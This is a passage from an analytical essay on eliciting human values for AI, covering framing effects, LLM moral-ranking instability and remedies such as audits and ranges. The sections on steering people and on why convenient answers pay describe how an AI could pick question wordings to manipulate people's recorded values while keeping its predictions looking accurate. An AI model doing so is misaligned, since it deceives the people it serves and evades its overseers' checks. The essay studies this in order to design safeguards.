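About half of the first effect is therefore ordinary instability, and vividness had no effect beyond that instability. The researchers report similar patterns in larger models. Their value-laden versions were supposed to preserve the facts, but one changed "a post with harmful ideology" to "a contested idea raising an open debate", and a person could reasonably answer those two questions differently.

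### Rankings that depend on order

In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether models' moral choices fit any ranking. A ranking requires transitivity, which means that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C. Five models read pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as physical cruelty and disloyalty, and picked the worse one. The researchers used six sets of descriptions of different severity and presented every pair in both orders.

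They estimated each model's probability of picking each option. In 36 of 60 tests, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking, but the model put at least 90% on the higher-ranked option every time in only eight. Reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. That figure slightly exaggerates the instability, because the models had seven kinds of wrong to rank, and two nearly tied wrongs swapping places counts as a new ranking. But some changes were large. In one set, Grok's answers moved physical cruelty from the worst wrong to the second least serious.

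These results count against averaging, which is how Armstrong would deal with variation between phrasings. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all the sets and both orders, four of the five models appeared to have a sensible ranking, with cruelty at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking matched none that the model had given in any individual test. Some invented probabilities show how this can happen:

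| Presentation | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Implied ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 90% | 90% | 40% | None: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A |
| Second order | 40% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 65% | A, B, C |

Predicted answers could look orderly after averaging even if the predictor had no stable ranking. Wasson and colleagues tested the models without letting them reason first. Reasoning might make the models' choices more consistent, but consistent predictions could still be wrong about the person.

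### AI interviewers

An AI can also interview people itself. In a pilot study, 40 people had a chat interview with either a trained human or an AI called *AInterviewer* (2026), and knew which they had. The AI wrote its questions much faster and asked many more of them. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares the two sets of interviews and reports no significant difference in how relevant or specific the answers were. The study was too small to rule out that answers to the human interviewers scored half a point higher on the five-point scale for specificity.

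An AI has less freedom in a telephone survey because it reads out a fixed list of questions. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an AI that conducted a 123-question opinion survey, and 86% of the people who finished it reported a neutral or positive experience. People may also be more honest with a machine. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of voice interviewers, suggests using them for topics such as money and sex, where people tend to give human interviewers respectable-sounding answers.

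These results are about the quality of the interviews. They don't show whether the AI asked leading questions, or whether people would have made the same moral judgments with a human interviewer or a fixed questionnaire. An interviewer can steer people and still get specific, relevant answers, and an AI that asks more questions has more chances to steer them.

Tests of adaptive questioning often can't detect whether the questions create the preferences they are meant to find. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained to ask a series of questions that would fill in a user's profile. It did this better than an untrained version, but the users were other models that answered from profiles written beforehand. No question could create a preference in these simulated users, so a leading question that might do a lot of harm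 with a person would do none in the test.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) was an early demonstration that a trained system can steer people by selecting what they see. The researchers trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict what someone would do next, then trained a second system, the adversary, to control the first. They tested the adversary on 157 new people, using the first network to track each person's likely next choice.

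People chose repeatedly between two squares, each of which sometimes gave a reward. The adversary's goal was to get them to pick one particular square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. People picked the target square 70% of the time, though equal rewards might suggest 50%. The adversary assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that one.

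The method also worked in two other tasks:

- People had to press a key when they saw one kind of shape and hold back when they saw another. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, but it raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7.
- In an investment game, one adversary built up people's trust with generous repayments and then kept more of the money. Another, trained to make the outcome fair, narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

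None of these tasks involved moral judgment, and people were learning from rewards rather than consulting their values. But a rule that an AI must use "saved" and "die" equally often resembles the first experiment's rule about 25 rewards each. If the AI can still choose the wording for each case, it could use "saved" where that changes the verdict and "die" where the answer is already certain.

The adversary's success also depended on an accurate model of people. In simulations, an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to make the target choice only 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an adversary trained against that network. Armstrong's scheme needs the best possible predictor of a person's answers, and an AI could use the same predictor to choose questions that would lead to a particular result.

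Later studies used conversations instead of squares. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), people discussed public policy with a language model. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when its instructions explicitly steered it towards them, and in 8.8% when they did not. The link between these cues and changes in belief was mixed, so counting them is a poor way to measure influence. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett studied open advice, which people can recognise and discount. The influence is less obvious when an AI chooses between two wordings that both sound fair.

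### Why convenient answers pay

An AI doesn't need a preferred moral outcome to benefit from slanted questions. Suppose its designers reward it for predicting answers correctly. If a share p of people choose an option, the best single guess is right with probability

the larger of p and 1 − p

An AI's best guess about a person's answer is least accurate when people are evenly divided, so an AI scored on accuracy gains from any wording that makes more of them agree. In DeKay's experiment, 25% of people chose the gamble when a question about gains described both halves of every outcome, and 11% did when it mentioned only selected halves. Guessing that each person will reject the gamble is therefore right 75% of the time for the complete question and 89% for the incomplete one. An AI that could choose between the questions would use the one that leaves out half the information. Its reported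 confidence would still be accurate, so checking its predictions against people's answers would not expose the problem.

Rewarding an AI for approval creates a similar incentive. Suppose Ana's choice of programme depends on the wording. If the AI asks her only "saved" questions and then shows her a profile describing her as preferring a guaranteed rescue, the profile will match every answer she remembers giving. A fair mixture of wordings would produce a contradictory profile, which she might well rate lower.

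An AI rewarded for learning something new would instead look for questions whose answers it could not predict. It might spend most of its time on the cases where Ana's answers depend on the wording, and record whichever answer it happened to get as a discovery.

The most direct evidence for these incentives comes from researchers who deliberately acted on a similar one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the assumptions of the algorithm that would learn from them. Participants compared pairs of paths a vehicle took across a grid as it collected coins and headed for a goal. One type of algorithm assumes people prefer the path that has earned more points so far, while another assumes they prefer the path with better decisions, which may have earned fewer points but ended closer to the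 goal.

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" made people's answers fit the first assumption slightly but significantly better. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" moved answers towards the second, but not significantly. Each group had only nine people. In a follow-up with ten per group, a question designed to produce one pattern of answers significantly strengthened a different one. Teaching people to follow the assumption had much stronger effects than rewording the question, at least when they then answered questions about the same task.

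Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a good reason to do this. They had taught every participant how the points worked, so the goal had a correct description, and answers that fitted the algorithm often helped it recover that description. With moral questions, nobody has the correct description. A better fit between the answers and the algorithm would therefore look like progress whether the AI had understood people more accurately or had taught them to answer in its own terms. The researchers also wrote the questions, so the experiments show that the method can work but not that an AI would discover it.

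### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published experiment in which an AI chose the wording of moral hypotheticals to make people's answers add up to a set of values fixed in advance. The pieces for one exist. It could work like this:

1. Researchers write many versions of, say, 40 moral cases. Independent reviewers who don't know the purpose remove any version that is false, incomplete or obviously slanted.
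2. A large group of people answer a random selection, and an AI learns to predict how each version will affect a given person.
3. New participants each get a target by coin toss. For half, the AI tries to produce a record of someone who puts saving the most lives first. For the rest, it aims for someone who puts not killing first. Everyone judges the same 40 cases, and the AI controls only the wording and the order.
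4. Two comparison groups get randomly chosen wordings and a fixed questionnaire.
5. A standard method, chosen beforehand, turns each person's answers into a set of values.

Because the targets are assigned at random, any systematic difference between the two targeted groups' recorded values would measure how much the AI controlled those values. If the AI could move the share of people recorded as putting lives first from 45% to 55%, the researchers would need about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Comparing these groups with the group given random wordings would show how much of the effect came from choosing the questions strategically rather than just varying them.

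A week later, everyone should answer the same new questions. If the two targeted groups still differed, the AI would have changed the participants' values; otherwise, it would have changed only the record of them. The researchers could then show participants the wordings they hadn't seen and ask whether they still accepted the values recorded for them.

In a version closer to Armstrong's scheme, the AI would choose the wordings and also predict the answers, and participants would see the questions only after it had finished. Comparing its predictions with their real answers would distinguish a model that fails by misjudging people from one that fails by choosing questions that suit its target, even though it predicts people well.

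## Repairing the procedure

Survey researchers already have methods for handling the effects of wording and question order. The weakest methods spread these effects evenly across the answers without removing them.

### Balancing order and wording

Counterbalancing means giving half the respondents one order of questions and half the other. It would cancel the effect of order if each case changed answers to the other equally, but seeing Push first changes answers to Switch far more than the reverse. Averaging the two orders in the Göttingen experiment gives Switch 3.38 out of 6, slightly below the middle of the scale, while people who judged it alone gave it 4.45. Counterbalancing doesn't settle which of these numbers is the public's view of Switch.

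Counterbalancing is even less useful for a single person, who can see a question for the first time only once. An AI could predict the person's answers in both orders, but it would then need a rule for combining them.

Using several wordings keeps any one phrase from dominating, but it creates a distortion of its own. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out that people who follow the wording split evenly when two wordings are equally common, whatever everyone else thinks. This pulls the average towards 50%. Suppose a referendum needs a two-thirds majority, half the voters follow the wording, and 80% of the others are in favour. Average support is then

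½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%

and the referendum fails. Equal shares are also a choice that somebody makes, and in the disease problem the majority changed sides when the share of "saved" questions passed 56%.

### Showing people both versions

A more ambitious repair is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which they stand by. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell students who made imaginary retirement investments. The students faced the same gambles in several formats, such as in two stages and with the stages combined. When a student's answers conflicted, the researchers put both on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students could change either answer, both or neither.

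The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs of answers. They revised only 1.9% of the pairs they were shown that already agreed, so they weren't changing answers just because someone had asked. By the end of the session, the inconsistency rate had fallen from 22.4% to 8.4%.

But people can become consistent without settling on a view. A student might resolve a conflict one way in the first session and the opposite way in the second. Students' initial choices matched across sessions 68.1% of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2%. Some students saw different sums of money in the two sessions, but among those who saw the same sums, agreement rose similarly, from 72.5% to 77.7%. Reconsidering removed most of the contradictions within a session but only a little of the variation between sessions.

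When students revised their answers, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake, and 38.4% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues take the second reason as a sign that people had come to understand their preferences better. That may be right, but Armstrong's short questions were supposed to avoid changing what people want. When students kept conflicting answers, they usually said that the two situations were different enough to justify them.

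Showing people two of their answers side by side also suggests to them that the answers should match. Students rarely said they had revised to please the experimenters, but people may not notice or admit such a motive. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the existing methods as involving some "education" or "preaching". For one of these methods, described in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow before letting them choose between lotteries. Many wanted to follow the standard rules and revised their choices to fit. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky had found that people kept breaking such rules even after reading the arguments for them.

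One kind of conflict in the Cornell study did not diminish at all. Some students chose differently between the same two investments depending on whether they had first turned down a safe payment to reach that choice. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that the lost payment changed the point from which students counted gains and losses, but the version of this explanation they tested did not fit the data. If conflicts over reference points tend to persist when people reconsider, then reconsidering may not resolve the disease problem either, since Tversky and Kahneman also explained it by a change in reference point. Ana might compare both wordings and still be drawn to a different answer under each.

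All of these experiments used choices about money, but moral conflicts could be easier or harder to settle. Whoever runs the procedure must also decide which questions are equivalent enough to put on the same screen, and how to word the request to reconsider.

### Counting only what holds in every wording

Economists have worked out what can be said about people's preferences if nobody resolves the conflicts for them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose counting a preference only if no frame reverses it. They write x P* y, which means that x is unambiguously chosen over y, if

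the person never chooses y when x is available, under any frame

A frame here is any feature of a choice that affects a person's behaviour but that an outsider choosing for them would ignore. An arbitrary number the person has just seen is a frame, but the colour of a car is not, because it stays the same whoever picks the car.

Someone might ask for 40 cents to listen to an unpleasant noise after seeing a low number, but 60 cents after seeing a high one. The rule implies that they are better off listening for 70 cents and refusing 30 cents, but it doesn't settle whether they are better off accepting 50 cents. It also doesn't settle Ana's choice between the two programmes.

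Bernheim and Rangel prove that preferences counted in this way never form a cycle, no matter how erratic the person's choices are. They also prove that any rule that settles more comparisons will sometimes contradict a choice the person made. If framing effects are small, the results are close to those of ordinary economics.

The drawback of this caution is that each additional frame can only remove verdicts. With DeKay's standard wordings, at least 24% of people would get no verdict. Adding the versions that mentioned only selected halves of each outcome raises that minimum to 71%. A question-writer who dislikes someone's preference can therefore exclude it by finding one wording that reverses it, even if a hundred others do not.

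To prevent this, Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices that people make while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Answers to DeKay's half-descriptions might be excluded for a similar reason, if tests showed that readers failed to work out the missing half. Answers to "400 people will die" are harder to exclude, because most readers seem to understand that wording.

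Bernheim and Rangel are wary of the simpler rule of going with whatever the person chooses under most frames. Anyone can add variations of a frame, so the number of frames that favor a choice means little, and an unusual way of presenting a question may be the one that helps people think best. Someone therefore has to decide which frames to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel want evidence about how people process information to guide that decision, and critics can at least check that evidence.

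### Learning from people whom the wording does not move

Goldin and Reck's method can conclude more because it also assumes that a frame moves everyone it affects in the same direction. Under this assumption, nobody would choose the certain programme under "die" but the gamble under "saved". Anyone who chooses against the wording must therefore be unaffected by it, so the original disease results give the split used earlier, in which 22% always choose the certain programme, 28% always choose the gamble and 50% follow the wording.

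Among the people whom the wording doesn't move, the share who prefer the certain programme is

22 / (22 + 28) = 44%

The method works even though each person answered only once and nobody knows which individuals are consistent. It requires researchers to assign the wordings at random. It also assumes that the wording makes no difference to which programme a person really prefers, and that a consistent choice reveals a preference. The last assumption can fail, because someone who overlooks the same fact under both wordings will make the same mistaken choice under either.

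For the whole population, the method gives only limits. If none of the people who follow the wording really prefer the certain programme, 22% of everyone does, and if all of them do, 72% does. The limits widen if some people move against the wording:

| Assumption | Prefer the certain programme, among people the wording doesn't move | Prefer it, among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves against the wording | 44% | 22% to 72% |
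| Some people may move against it | 0% to 44% | 0% to 94% |

Even when a majority chooses the same option under each wording, the conclusion depends on whether we assume that a wording never turns anyone away from the option it favors. With that assumption, DeKay's standard results imply that between 52% and 76% of people prefer the certain option. Without it, the lower limit is 28%, so most people could prefer the gamble even though a majority chose the certain option under each wording.

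The 44% may not be a good estimate for everyone, because people who resist a frame may differ from people who don't. Someone with a strong preference is harder to sway, so if supporters of the gamble feel more strongly than opponents, they will be overrepresented among people who answer consistently. Goldin and Reck found a difference of this general kind in data on company pension plans, where employees more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining.

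Researchers can try to correct for such differences by comparing people of similar education or experience. They can also make people easier to sway, for example by having them memorise a ten-digit number, and see whose answers change. Suppose this reduced the share who always choose the certain programme from 22% to 12%, and the share who always choose the gamble from 28% to 23%. Two thirds of the 15% who started following the wording (10 out of 15) would then be people who prefer the certain programme. That is evidence about people whom the wording had nearly swayed before, but not about the 50% who already followed it. The method also works only if the intervention changes how easily people are swayed, which the forced delay in the philosophers' experiment did not do.

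None of this shows what Ana wants. She is one of the 50% whose answers follow the wording, and an AI that assigned her the preference of consistent people with her education would be recording other people's preference as hers. Fischhoff suspected that many survey answers reflect no existing preference. If that is true of people who follow the wording, the 44% is all there is to know, but it describes only half the population.

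### Weighting and excluding answers

Instead of setting unsteady answers aside completely, an AI could give them less weight. One simple rule uses the share r of people, or of one person's repeated answers, that reverse when the question stays the same:

weight = 1 − 2r

Answers can be weighted by stability, from 1 for an answer that never reverses to 0 for one that reverses half the time. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, within about a week, 20% of people reversed their answer about diverting poisonous gas and 10% reversed their answer about pushing a man off a footbridge. Diverting would get a weight of 0.6 and pushing 0.8, so verdicts on pushing would count a third more. People mostly reject pushing, so a rule that looks purely statistical would strengthen a prohibition on killing. Weighting by confidence has a different weakness, because the philosophers who said their opinions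 were stable were swayed as much as the others.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose treating answers differently according to why they vary. They would exclude or downweight answers from people with no opinion, keep answers that people construct on the spot but interpret them cautiously, and repair questions that people misunderstand. To tell these cases apart, a survey has to repeat some questions in later sessions, reword others and shuffle the order. They also note that survey answers shift dramatically when people may say "I don't know". Offering that option is an easy way to avoid collecting opinions that nobody holds.

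Consistency checks cannot catch a misunderstanding that is itself consistent. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every check, and so will someone who always takes "forbidden" to mean "illegal".

The crudest rule is to drop inconsistent respondents, which changes whose views count, as the reversed majority verdicts on harmful prompts showed. In a scheme for one person, the AI could only drop questions, and it would tend to lose the close cases that show how the person weighs one value against another.

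### Letting people decide which answers count

Armstrong's solution is to let meta-preferences decide. If Ana thinks that her reaction to deaths should override her reaction to survivors, the AI can follow the "die" wording and recommend the gamble. This respects her more than a statistical rule would, but wording can sway her meta-preference too. The questions "Should we face up to how many people a programme leaves to die?" and "Should we focus on the people we can save?" both invite a yes.

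Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice between choices as one more choice, made under its own frame. Under their rule, adding it to the record can leave more comparisons undecided but never fewer, unless somebody has already decided that it outranks the choices it is about. If the person is asked to confirm that decision, their answer is a choice at a third level, and so on with "no logical stopping point". Choices at different levels can also contradict one another, however many levels are added.

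In one example, a person wants one thing in advance and another when temptation comes. Asking them beforehand which wish should count doesn't settle the matter, because they would also be answering that question while the temptation is far away.

The regress may not always be a problem in practice. If Ana gave the same meta-preference under many wordings, at different times and after seeing both sides, it would be hard to object to the AI stopping there. There is little evidence on whether people's views at this level are that steady. The order of cases did not reliably change philosophers' general principles, but Rehren found that people's answers to general moral statements were no more stable over time than their answers to dilemmas. When answers at this level vary, the designer has to choose where to stop.

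### The person without the biases

Another possible repair is to ask what Ana would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes she has within her a flawless reasoner with complete and consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology prevents it from acting on them. They see no psychological reason to believe such a reasoner exists.

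One of their examples is an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to part with it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Being given a mug seems a poor reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

They also imagine a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give him unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control, but leave his feelings unchanged. This improved Joe knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, and he may realise that the position of the food is irrelevant. Nothing in economics or the theory of rational choice guarantees that he can rank the two, because there is no formula for weighing health against enjoyment.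 So his old inconsistency may not have been a failure to work out the answer.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. The choices in the combined gambles, which everyone corrected after seeing the totals, are also plain mistakes. The disease problem looks more like the cafeteria case, since Ana can know that the wording is irrelevant and still have no way to weigh a sure rescue against sure deaths.

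The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues criticise, has replied that corrected preferences need not exist in anyone's mind. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he sees them as an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can affirm or dispute. Armstrong could reply similarly, because he treats his method as defining people's values rather than discovering them. This reply answers the charge of bad psychology, but it makes the person's right to dispute the account essential, and the designers still write the first draft of that account.

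### Limits on the question-writer

Every repair leaves some decision open, so the remaining safeguards restrict whoever makes it. If designers published all the questions, the weights and the rule for combining answers, outsiders could see whether "saved" appeared far more often than "die". But they could not see which wordings the writer had tried and discarded, and they might not notice that a whole subject was missing.

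Even when the rules are fixed in advance, a writer can privately test many of them beforehand. Designers could reduce that risk by committing to a rule before anyone can predict people's answers well, but a rule chosen that early is more likely to contain mistakes. They could also draw the questions at random from a large published pool, though whoever chooses the questions for the pool would still influence the result.

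Rival authors could each write half the questions. In the earlier model, where support averages 45% across fair wordings, an author who used the most favorable of ten wordings got 54%. A rival who used the least favorable of ten would get 36%, so the two halves would average 45% and the slants would cancel. But if one author could search through 100 wordings and the rival only ten, the average would be about 48%. The safeguard works only if the rivals have similar predictors and similar search budgets. Someone also has to choose the rivals, and the safeguard doesn't protect views that neither of them has any interest in.

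Audits are more promising. An auditor rewords a sample of the questions and checks whether the answers change. One question is weak evidence, because about one honest wording in 15 would be as far above average as the best of ten wordings typically is. But suppose the auditor drew one fair rewording at random for each of 100 questions. The auditor's average would rarely differ from an honest writer's by more than 2 points. It would differ by about 9 points from the average of a writer who had used the best of ten wordings every time.

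The audit needs a baseline because some answers change even when nothing important in the question does. It could partly follow Hwang and colleagues, who tested language models using plain paraphrases as a baseline and swapped the option labels to detect a preference for one position. An audit of people would also have to repeat some questions unchanged. Hwang and colleagues used a language model to check that the reworded cases kept the same facts. Its ratings had moderate to strong correlations with human ratings (0.62 to 0.81), which is not close enough agreement to leave that check to an AI alone. Even a perfect audit of wording would not detect a biased selection of cases.

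Making the predictor itself less sensitive to wording would be a mistake if it hid a conflict that the person really has. Hwang and colleagues found that simple instructions and other existing fixes made language models more sensitive to framing. Their own method reduced the sensitivity by steering the model's internal processing towards a stable set of values, but those values were the model's. If a predictor of Ana were made consistent in this way, its answers would reflect the model's values instead of hers.

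The most honest safeguard is to report a range of values for an outcome instead of one number. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that a single utility function assumes people can compare every pair of options, and they suggest intervals as one alternative. An AI could then record that Ana clearly prefers either programme to doing nothing but has no settled preference between them.

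A range can mislead too, because its width depends on the wordings tried. In DeKay's experiment, the range of support for the gamble was about three times as wide with the selective wordings as with the standard ones. A writer could make people's values look settled by using only wordings with similar effects, or could justify almost any answer by adding wordings until the range included it.

A range also doesn't determine which programme to fund. When the epidemic comes, the AI has to fund one, ask Ana, or leave the decision to somebody with the authority to make it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles rather than anyone's preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A public health AI might then have an agreed rule for taking risks with people's lives. The negotiators could argue about the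 rule's wording, which people can't do when an AI only predicts their answers, but someone would still have to write the first version.
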